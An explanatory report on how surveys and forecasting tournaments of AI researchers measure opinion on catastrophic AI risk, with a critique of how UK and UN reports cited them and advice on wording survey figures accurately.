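By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. But taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot.

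On AI the two groups differed. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
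| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Their median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. This is evidence that the AI experts had a better sense of how fast the field was moving, but it's weaker than four separate results would be. All four questions are about whether AI would improve quickly, so a forecaster who is wrong on one is probably wrong on the others, and the four should count as closer to one test.

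On the climate questions, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Specialists may generally expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate on AI.

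The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. For now, we can't use short-range accuracy to decide whose view of 2100 to prefer.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Before then, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should be more useful for tracking changes of opinion. It surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its results can't simply come from different people answering. But it collects predictions of AI progress, which can change without a change in how many experts fear a catastrophe.

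### Why errors about capabilities don't settle the risk

Both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, and it's tempting to conclude that they must also have underestimated the danger. That doesn't follow, because the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on two things:

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe, if it does)

Results like the Olympiad gold medal bear mostly on the first factor. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even with doubts about timing set aside, the superforecasters' median was still below the experts' original 2%. The sceptics in the follow-up already expected very capable AI by 2100, and mainly doubted that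 it would have a reason to kill everyone or be able to.

The follow-up included a question on whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, though the sceptics' estimate of existential risk was much lower. Neither group expected the result to change that risk much. The median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median concerned participant put it at 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

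People don't always correctly predict what will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues note that concerned participants mostly didn't expect new policies to affect their estimates much, yet some lowered their estimates when policymakers began to pay attention. The sceptics may have become more worried since 2023, but someone would have to ask them to find out.

### Which group a report should cite

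If a report uses the numbers to show how opinion divides among AI researchers, the superforecasters don't belong in the count, because they aren't AI researchers. The tournament's AI experts don't give a usable count either, because they were about 30 volunteers, chosen for expertise from people who had applied, and no one can say what share of the field they represent. A survey such as ESPAI is still the better source for the size of each camp, despite its problems with non-response and wording.

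A report that uses the numbers as evidence of the risk itself should cite both groups, because their figures for extinction differ about eightfold. Superforecasters' skill at forecasting is a weak reason to cite them alone, since they were no more accurate than the experts on the questions resolved so far. The experts came closer on AI progress, but that is also a weak reason to cite only them, because participants' accuracy had no clear relation to how much risk they saw.

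The two medians should appear side by side, for the same outcome and date, and should not be averaged. The midpoint between 0.38% and 3% is about 1.7%, which is neither group's median. Pooling all the participants would be no better, because the result would depend on how many people from each group the institute happened to recruit. The report should also mention that the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

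A panel that accepts the argument against using such probabilities in policy can reasonably leave out both groups' estimates and still report how many researchers hold each view. But if a panel prints only the researchers' median beside a discussion of how serious the risk is, it has in practice cited one group as evidence, and it should print the superforecasters' figure too.

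## How government and intergovernmental reports have used the surveys

In October 2023 the British government cited four surveys of AI researchers in a paper on the risks of advanced AI. All four included questions about catastrophe, but the paper doesn't give any of the answers. It says instead that "many experts" thought losing control of AI was very unlikely, and that "many experts" were concerned about it.

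### Surveys cited for dates but not for danger

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, used survey results to discuss when AI might match people. The department reported that in some surveys of published machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw a greater than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. It added that some people had criticised these surveys.

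A footnote names the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI and the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. It gives their response rates (17% for ESPAI 2022 and 20% for the other two) and warns of possible bias from unmeasured traits. That is fairly good practice, although the department left out the question wording and the spread of answers. The respondent counts also need checking, because the footnote lists 406 for 2016 and 734 for 2022, while the ESPAI team gives 352 and 738.

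The department then wrote that many, "if not most, other researchers" don't expect AI to match human performance within twenty years. The word "other" suggests a separate group, but the same people could easily belong to both. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of matching human performance by 2035 thinks it probably won't happen by then. ESPAI 2022's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines within about 37 years, so many of its respondents would also have said they didn't expect them within twenty.

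For that sentence the department cited an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus and a fourth survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey. In the same sentence it wrote that these researchers "do not agree that it is a concern", but it didn't say which survey result supports this. Most respondents to the Metasurvey didn't agree that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and the department may have had this result in mind, but it didn't mention that 36% did agree.

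The department gave weaker evidence that "many experts" hold each of two views on loss of control. For the view that it is very unlikely, the department cited a single article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who argue that talk of the end of humanity distracts from present harms. For the view that it is a concern, the department cited Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the 2023 statement on extinction, whose signatories included more than 100 AI professors. As with any open letter, the number of signatories doesn't show what share of the field agrees.

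ESPAI 2022 included a question on loss of control that covered exactly this risk, and the median answer was 10%. Only 162 people answered it, so the department might reasonably have thought the figure too weak to print, but it didn't say so.

### What "highly unlikely" meant

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published a companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, on 25 October 2023. The office had consulted more than 50 experts, including Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

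The office wrote that expert surveys use different questions and definitions, and that some have small samples, poor design or selection bias. Its source for the last three weaknesses is an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose title is a question about whether half of AI researchers really see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. The 10% figure matches the median answer to ESPAI 2022's question on loss of control. The office cited a critic of the figure but didn't print the figure itself, so its readers will see it only if they follow the reference.

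Despite these doubts, the office reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. That range covers only the headline results of different surveys, so individual answers must have varied far more. It also leaves out ESPAI 2022's forecast of a 50% chance by about 2164 that machines could do every occupation.

The office was more careful with its own interviews. The experts it spoke to expected artificial general intelligence at dates ranging from 2025 to 2070, or never. The office noted that this wasn't a large survey and that it doesn't claim the sample is representative.

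The office gave no range for existential risk, which it defined as human extinction or societal collapse. It wrote that many experts consider the risk very unlikely, but cited nobody. It added that others worry that nobody can independently test such scenarios, or that the subject will draw attention from more certain risks. Both groups are sceptical in some way. The office mentioned people who take the risk seriously only as calling on governments to make it a priority, although it concluded that the evidence couldn't rule the threat out.

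From about note 80, the note numbers in the text are one higher than those in the reference list, which makes the sources harder to check. A reader who looks up the source for the second group of sceptics finds *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* instead.

According to the executive summary, many experts see an existential threat as "highly unlikely". The paper also reproduces the probability yardstick used by British intelligence analysts, on which "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20% and "remote chance" means 0 to 5%. On that scale, the experts whom the office presents as sceptics would put the risk at two to four times ESPAI's median of 5%, and all of them would be in the group that puts it at 10% or more. The office almost certainly meant a smaller probability, since the body of the paper uses "very low likelihood" instead, but the paper doesn't specify how much smaller.

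The phrase changed again in City AM's newspaper report *No10*, which attributed the "highly unlikely" view to experts in the Government Office for Science. The office had attributed it to an unspecified number of experts in general.

### The UN's pulse check

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI commissioned its own survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, and published the results in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024).

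Staff of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology ran the survey from 13 to 25 May 2024. They invited people from their own contacts and the advisory body's, including participants in its consultations. While the survey was open, they added experts, especially from regions often neglected in debates about AI, by following up referrals from early respondents and contacting regional networks. Recruiting through referrals, known as snowball sampling, makes a response rate hard to define, and the UN's description of the method doesn't include one.

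The survey got answers from 348 people in 68 countries. Half of them (175) were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. Another 67 came from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. There were 72 people from the US and 14 from China. By country of residence, the Western share rises to 57%. There were 191 men and 155 women.

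The UN calls this a "strong, balanced global sample". It is balanced by sex and between Western countries and the rest, but less so by expertise. Respondents could report more than one kind of expertise. About three-quarters reported expertise in the politics, law, ethics or government of AI, while a little over a third (roughly 127 people) reported technical expertise in training or developing it. The results therefore reflect the views of AI policy specialists more than those of AI researchers, and a report shouldn't present them alongside ESPAI's as if both surveys had sampled the same field.

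The questions all looked 18 months ahead. Respondents first said whether they expected technical change and adoption to speed up, and 74% expected faster technical change while 89% expected faster adoption. Then they rated their concern that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread", on a five-point scale from "not concerned" to "very concerned". Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. They also rated 14 areas of harm:

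| Area of harm | Very concerned | Concerned or very concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 51% | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 46% | 75% |
| Inequality arising from unequal control of AI | 48% | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 42% | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 38% | 67% |
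| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 33% | 65% |
| Human rights violations | 37% | 61% |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 29% | 61% |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields such as medicine | 32% | 58% |
| Environmental harms | 26% | 55% |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 27% | 54% |
| Harms to workers | 22% | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 16% | 42% |
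| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 11% | 38% |

The item on unintended autonomous actions, which comes closest to what ESPAI asked about, ranks thirteenth out of 14. The survey behind this ranking covered only an 18-month period, so the answers don't cover a disaster in the 2030s. It also didn't ask about extinction or ask for probabilities. The ranking therefore doesn't show that experts around the world doubt AI will escape human control.

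The size of the concerned group also depends on the cutoff, as it does in ESPAI. On that item, 16% were very concerned, 42% at least concerned, 68% at least somewhat concerned, and 86% at least slightly concerned. The UN used the "at least concerned" cutoff and wrote that fewer than half were concerned. The 18 months ended in November 2025, so a report written today can cite these answers only as a record of what people expected in 2024.

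African respondents had the highest overall concern, averaging 4.26 on the scale of 1 to 5, and those from Asia and the Pacific had the lowest, at 3.79. On unintended autonomous actions, respondents from outside the Western group averaged 3.28 and those inside it 2.95, one of the widest gaps in the survey. It's hard to say how much a third of a point matters, and the African respondents were those the UN's networks happened to reach. Still, the gap is evidence against assuming that everyone shares Western experts' priorities.

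The advisory body mainly used the survey to make that argument. It wrote that without inclusive representation, governments could set policy that misses the concerns of "portions of humanity". It also used the regional differences to support its proposals for an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue. This seems a better use of the data than citing a headline percentage, since the survey was designed to gather views from many regions, not to measure the size of any group.

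The report contains some minor errors. It says that "a plurality" of experts were concerned about harms for which the figures range from 65 to 78%, which are all majorities. For two of those figures, it cites the wrong lines of the chart. It also says that one in six of those who were very concerned about unintended harms expected AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk. Only 16% were very concerned about autonomous actions and 11% about interactions among AI systems, so one in six of that group is probably between 9 and 16 people.

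The UN digital library's summary of *Governing AI for humanity*, by the UN AI Advisory Body, describes the pulse check as the most comprehensive global exercise of its kind to date. That may be fair for the range of regions and harms it covers, but ESPAI had reached eight times as many people seven months earlier.

The ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, published a much weaker poll but labeled it more plainly. An annex to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives "informal polling results" from about 100 luncheon guests, who used an audience-response app to say how they felt about AI's impact on humanity. Few readers will mistake the guests for a sample of AI researchers.

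### Agreement within a panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, partly to document where scientists agree and disagree. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel, which published its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, in July 2026.

The executive summary doesn't describe how expert opinion divides, in numbers or in words. Members instead gave their own judgements that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The summary does include figures on other subjects, such as the United States' 75% share of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers.

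Writing this way avoids false balance but leaves out how much disagreement there is. The panel says the report represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. The advisory body had attached nearly the same disclaimer to *Governing AI for Humanity*, which it called a majority consensus. Readers can't tell from either disclaimer which points members disputed, how many members disputed them, or whether outside researchers would agree. The UN drew the scientific panel's 40 members from every region of the world, so the panel is more representative of countries, but it isn't a sample of AI researchers.

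Summaries by others can blur this further. *AI explained*, a guide to the panel's report by the UN information centre UNRIC, says "experts warn" that AI could become harder to monitor and govern. These experts are presumably the panel, but a reader could take them to be the whole field.

The panel can still use numbers to report disagreement. When the United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report, it said the first comprehensive one would follow in 2027.

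Governments announced the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Singer and Munga (2026) date the second full edition to 3 February 2026 in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a notice for the Carnegie Endowment. All three editions came out after the ESPAI 2023 results, so their writers had newer and larger samples available than the British drafters had in October 2023. Each edition's notes are worth checking as well as its text, since the British department put its response rates in a footnote.

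### What each document lets a reader check

For any statement about expert opinion, a reader should be able to find out who was asked, how many of them answered, what the question was, what the result was and how far the answers varied. The documents above compare as follows:

| Document and subject | Population | Response rate | Wording | Statistic | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
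| UK government discussion paper, human-level AI | Yes | Yes, in a note | No | Median above 10% by 2035 | No |
| The same paper, loss of control | "Many experts" on each side | No | No | No | No |
| UK government science office, human-level AI | Partly, through its references | No | No | 50% chance by 2040 to 2068 | Between surveys only |
| The same paper, existential risk | "Many experts" | No | No | No | No |
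| United Nations pulse check, harms within 18 months | Yes | No | Yes | Shares and averages | Yes |
| United Nations scientific panel, executive summary, catastrophic outcomes | No | No | No | No | No |

The pulse check comes out best, but it didn't ask about catastrophe. On catastrophe itself, none of these documents offers more than "many experts".

### The reasons for leaving the figures out

Both British papers make fair criticisms of the surveys' quality, but these don't explain the choice of results. ESPAI 2022's 17% response rate and sampling frame affect its results on dates as well as those on extinction. The department printed a result on dates with a caveat, and could have done the same for extinction, adding that far fewer people had answered that question.

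Another possible reason is that the department concludes that these risks need more research "regardless of likelihood". A paper that only recommends research can reasonably omit a probability. This reason is weaker for a government deciding how much to spend or what to ban, because those choices depend partly on how likely the harm is. Even when funding research, officials might want to know whether a handful of researchers or a large minority are calling for it.

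The UN advisory body wrote that it focused on near-term matters "based on science and grounded in fact" because its members didn't know whether a "utopian or dystopian future" was more likely, though they had met people who feared extinction. That was a good reason not to present a probability of extinction as a finding, but the body could still have reported how many experts fear it.

The Government Office for Science pointed out that many of the experts who say artificial general intelligence is imminent have a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally can't see inside the models. This is a reason to report separate figures for company and university researchers instead of merging them into "many experts", which hides the difference.

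The reviewers might have disagreed about what to include. The expert panel that commented on the department's paper included Arvind Narayanan, who has since argued that policymakers should ignore such aggregate figures, and Paul Christiano, who has since defended ESPAI's figures as unlikely to be badly distorted. The department says the paper doesn't represent the panel's views, so neither man's position explains what the paper left out.

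The strongest practical argument for leaving out survey figures is probably that people repeat a number without its caveats, as in Gizmodo's headline about a 5% chance of extinction. But City AM changed the meaning of "many experts" just as easily, and its readers had no figure to check the claim against. A survey that 17% of researchers answered is weak evidence of how the field divides, and the one article behind the department's "many experts thinking the likelihood is very low" is weaker still.

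## Wording the statement: a worked example

A panel that wants to replace the phrase "many experts" can base its statement on ESPAI 2023, the best-documented survey that asked AI researchers for probabilities. If the first draft reads, "Many AI researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, while others disagree," six changes would let a reader check it.

1. Name the population and the date. "Researchers who published in 2022 at six leading AI venues" replaces "AI researchers". They answered in October 2023, so the verbs belong in the past tense ("respondents gave", not "researchers believe").
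2. Give the response rate before any result. In the discussion under Grace's summary of the survey, lilly complained that the preprint gave its response rate only around page 20, when the usual practice in her or his own field is to put it up front.
3. Quote the words that name the outcome, and state the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever build such machines could put the overall risk well below the number they typed.
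4. Put the shares for three thresholds (5%, 10% and 25%) in one sentence.
5. Describe the spread, both among respondents and across the four wordings.
6. Add a survey that points elsewhere.

For the last of these, a survey that asked nearly the same question and got a different answer is a good choice. The 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues fits because it used the same five outcomes, according to Grace and colleagues. Its median for "extremely bad" was 2%, while ESPAI found 5% in both 2016 and 2022, so the survey's date alone doesn't explain the lower figure. Rounding may explain part of the difference.

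The Generation Lab's 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors would be a poor choice as a contrast to ESPAI. In the poll, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", but most ESPAI respondents were optimists too, including many who were worried about catastrophe, so the two surveys may well agree.

### A sentence, a paragraph and a box

If the report has room for only one sentence, it could print this:

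> In October 2023, 15% of the AI researchers contacted for a survey replied. Of these respondents, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. Another 42% put the chance below 5%.

The sentence is long, but shortening it means leaving something out. The 42% should be cut last, because without it readers can't tell whether the other 62% gave answers close to 10% or close to zero.

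A paragraph has room for the other wordings and the second survey:

> AI researchers disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of the 18,459 it reached (15%) took part. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of the 2,704 who then judged the long-run effects, 58% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more, 38% at 10% or more, and about 10% at 25% or more. The median answer was 5%. When asked directly about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording. A 2019 survey of a similar group, with 524 respondents, found a median of 2%. Researchers who are worried about AI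 may have been more likely to reply, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

A box can show the answers themselves:

In October 2023, 2,704 respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI assumed that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. For "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", 42% of them gave a probability under 5%, 20% gave 5% to under 10%, 28% gave 10% to under 25%, and 10% gave 25% or more. The survey was taken by 15% of the researchers contacted, so these shares may not hold for everyone invited. If researchers who would give 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as others, their true share of everyone invited would be about 23% instead of 38%. If they were only two-thirds as likely to reply, it would be about 48%.

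The third bar is longer than the second only because its band is three times as wide. Without the note, readers could mistake it for a second cluster of opinion. A panel with time to download the anonymised answers could draw a proper histogram.

### Three weak sentences

*"Experts put the risk at 5%."* This doesn't say which experts or what risk, and "put" suggests that they agree on a number. The 5% is a median. IFLScience made a related mistake when it reported that the "mean prediction" for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, when the mean was 16.2%. A better version is:

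> The median respondent to a 2023 survey of AI researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 5%, and the middle half of answers ran from about 1% to 20%.

*"Half of AI researchers think there is a 10% chance of extinction."* The "half" is the 51% from the question about losing control of AI, and the other wordings gave lower shares. These people gave *at least* 10%, the outcome included disempowerment, and respondents aren't the same as researchers. The journal version of the paper still switches between "at least" and "greater than" 10% for these results, so a writer who copies a phrase from it should copy "at least". A better version is:

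> Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome from AI at 10% or more.

*"Only 3% of researchers worry about extinction."* This comes from the University College London survey's open question about people's main worry, and "only" wrongly implies that everyone else is unconcerned. A better version is:

> In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. They were not asked how likely they thought it was.

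### A "broad consensus" in a treaty proposal

The next example comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would stop the development of AI far more capable than people. They write that there is a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that should be addressed. As part of their support, they cite the 38% of respondents in ESPAI 2023 who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

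The statement reports the survey result carefully. It gives the year, says the respondents came from top AI conferences, includes "at least", quotes the outcome, and mentions the assumption about machines outperforming people. But 62% of respondents gave the outcome less than a 10% chance, so the result is evidence of a divided field.

The survey is only part of their support. They back the word "consensus" itself with a 2024 article in *Science* by 25 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also cite the 2023 statement on extinction, Bengio's own estimate of 20%, and warnings from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This is good evidence that eminent researchers and company leaders take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how many others agree. Scher and colleagues also say in their introduction that experts differ. Their case for a treaty rests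 mainly on their own argument that nobody knows how to align such systems, so a more modest sentence would have done little to weaken it.

Their claim is also weaker than the word "consensus" makes it sound. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can easily agree that it is a threat someone should address. ESPAI had better evidence for that claim than the 38%, so the sentence could have read:

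> In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, and 54% called the problem of AI doing "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" very important or among the most important in the field. They disagreed widely about the chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 38% put it at 10% or more.

Different random subsets answered these questions, so a writer shouldn't add the shares together or treat them as one group of people.

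### When to leave a figure out

Some figures do more harm than good. A report should leave a figure out in any of these cases:

- The writer can't find out who was invited, how many answered or what the question was. This rules out the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, until its full account appears.
- Fewer than about 100 people answered. The margin of sampling error is then roughly ten percentage points either way, before any non-response bias.
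- The claim depends on a narrow majority, such as the 51%.
- The figure answers a different question from the one in the text, as when a share who want slower progress appears in a passage about extinction.
- The figure would have to appear without its population and threshold, for example in a headline or a slide title.

Some claims don't need a number because they hold under almost any assumption about the people who didn't reply. One is that concern about catastrophic risk isn't confined to a fringe of AI researchers, since at least 6% of those the ESPAI team reached, about 1,000 people, put the risk at 10% or more. Another is that researchers disagree widely about how large the risk is.

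A writer can also say that few respondents thought an extremely bad outcome more likely than not. Only one in ten gave it even a 25% chance on the long-run question, so even fewer must have given it more than 50%. The statement should say "respondents" because the people who didn't reply may hold different views.

The phrase "a growing number of researchers" usually appears without enough support. It requires two rounds of the same survey, and on ESPAI's long-run question the share of respondents giving a probability of 10% or more fell between 2022 and 2023. "Most AI researchers" and "consensus" are also best avoided in claims about the probability of catastrophe.

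### A checklist for any survey

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the leading professional body for US pollsters, publishes a list of what a survey team should disclose. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* aim to give outsiders enough information for "independent review and verification of research claims". Organisations that join its Transparency Initiative agree to publish the listed items as soon as they release results (AAPOR, 2023). The table applies the April 2021 list to ESPAI 2023. AAPOR amended its code in June 2026, so a writer should check the current text before citing it as the standard.

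| What to disclose | ESPAI 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| How the team collected data | Survey |
| Sponsor and who ran it | Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid; AI Impacts ran it with university researchers |
| Exact questions | Published in full |
| Population | Authors of 2022 papers at six AI venues |
| How the team found and recruited people | Emailed every author whose address it could find, and offered $50 |
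| Mode | Online, by private link |
| Dates | 11 to 24 October 2023, including the pilot |
| Sample size and precision | 2,704 on the long-run question, about two points either way |
| Weighting | No adjustment for who replied |
| Data processing | For the direct extinction questions, removed two answers below 0 or above 100 |
| Limitations | Non-response, sensitivity to wording, and doubt about which bad outcomes people had in mind |

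A few of these items belong in the report's text. The rest can go in a note, but the writer should be able to fill in every row before using a figure. AAPOR's main list doesn't include the response rate. Under the 2021 code, researchers supply on request the counts needed to calculate it. A report on AI risk should print the response rate anyway, since non-response is the largest source of doubt about these surveys.

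A complete checklist isn't proof of accuracy, since even a poll of guests at a summit on existential risk could pass it.

### Describing agreement without a count

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, describes how far scientists agree without polling them. Its 2010 guidance note on uncertainty, by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues, tells authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can also put a probability on an outcome, they use fixed phrases such as "likely" (at least 66%), "very unlikely" (at most 10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%).

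When the evidence isn't robust and agreement isn't high, the note lets authors report only the ratings for evidence and agreement. A panel on AI could write that extinction from AI is a possibility with "limited evidence, low agreement". This is honest and avoids giving a probability that nobody can justify.

Like "some experts think", "low agreement" could describe a field split 50 to 50 or one split 80 to 20. The rating is also the panel's own judgement, which readers can't check by counting. The scale works best alongside a survey figure, as in "agreement among researchers is low: 38% of respondents to a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance, and 42% gave less than 5%".

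### Formal expert elicitation

In a formal elicitation, a small group of specialists gives probabilities under a fixed procedure designed to reduce bias. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019) did this for sea level in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. At workshops in the United States and Britain, 22 specialists discussed the science and then individually estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level under set amounts of warming. Each gave a middle estimate and a range they judged 90% likely to contain the true value.

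They also answered test questions from their own field to which the team already knew the answers. The team gave more weight to people whose ranges on those questions were accurate and informative. With 5°C of warming, the combined median was 51 centimetres by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. In 2021, the IPCC drew on these results for its high-end sea-level projections, which it labelled low confidence.

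This procedure estimates the risk. It can't measure how many specialists hold each view, because the 22 participants were chosen rather than sampled. It would also be harder to do for AI. Ice specialists can test themselves against measurements of real ice sheets, but the obvious test questions for AI researchers are about near-term progress, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament short-range accuracy had almost no relation to participants' estimates of long-run risk. Weighting people by such a test might make the result look more precise without improving it much. For a panel that wants to know why specialists disagree, the structured discussion may be more useful than the final number.

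### A survey commissioned for the report

A panel that needs to know the size of each camp today could pay for a new survey. In the discussion under Grace's summary, lilly proposed inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each $100, on the grounds that this could raise the response rate and cost less. The cost of the payments depends on how many people accept:

| Response rate | Answers | Payments | Sampling error on a result of 38% |
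| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 600 | $60,000 | ±3.9 points |
| 30% | 1,200 | $120,000 | ±2.7 points |
| 60% | 2,400 | $240,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 100% | 4,000 | $400,000 | ±1.5 points |

By comparison, paying each of ESPAI's 2,778 respondents $50 would cost about $139,000, though AI Impacts roughly estimates $100,000 for about 2,000 payments. The smaller sample is a point or two less precise, but that is worth accepting if it reduces non-response bias. Paul Christiano, who defended the 2023 results, agreed that a smaller, better-paid sample could be a good way to measure that bias, and thought it might also waste less of researchers' time.

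Offering $100 may not work, given Grace's experience with that offer in 2022. lilly found it hard to believe that the offer had lowered the response rate and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. A commissioned survey could avoid this argument by randomly varying the payment, as Grace also suggests. For example, it could offer 3,000 people $100 and 1,000 people $300.

Suppose 20% of the lower-paid group reply, and 38% of those respondents are worried, meaning they give extinction at least a 10% chance. In the better-paid group, 40% reply and 30% of them are worried. Worried respondents then make up 7.6% of everyone invited in the lower-paid group (0.20 × 38%) and 12% in the better-paid group (0.40 × 30%). The larger payment therefore brought in another 20% of those invited, and 22% of these extra respondents were worried (4.4 / 20). If the 60% who never replied resemble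 the extra respondents, the share of worried people among everyone invited is about 25% (0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 22%). If 38% of respondents had been worried in both groups, the panel would have good reason to trust the lower-paid surveys too.

The payments in this example come to $60,000 for the first group and $120,000 for the second. Another commenter said the average in-depth project at the research group Rethink Priorities costs $70,000 to $100,000. If design and analysis cost about that much, the whole survey would cost roughly $250,000 to $280,000. The difference between the two groups would have a sampling error of about six points either way, so the survey could detect an eight-point gap but not a three-point one.

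The team could also depart from a purely random sample by inviting extra people from groups that would otherwise be too small to analyse, such as researchers at frontier AI companies, and then giving each of their answers less weight in the overall figure. Translating the questionnaire into Chinese would help reach people the English-language surveys miss, provided the team also looks for participants beyond author lists.

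With about 1,000 answers, there is room for two or three versions of the extinction question, each getting 300 to 500 answers. Adding many more would leave too few answers per version to compare them. One version should repeat ESPAI's wording exactly, so that the panel can see whether opinion has changed since 2023. Another could ask for the answer as "1 in X", and a third could separate extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered. Doing the same here would be a cheap way to catch misreadings before paying for the full survey.

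A survey like this could be done in time for an annual report, since the ESPAI team sent its first invitations in October 2023 and released a preprint in January 2024. The long wait for the 2024 results is a reason to fix a publication date in the contract.
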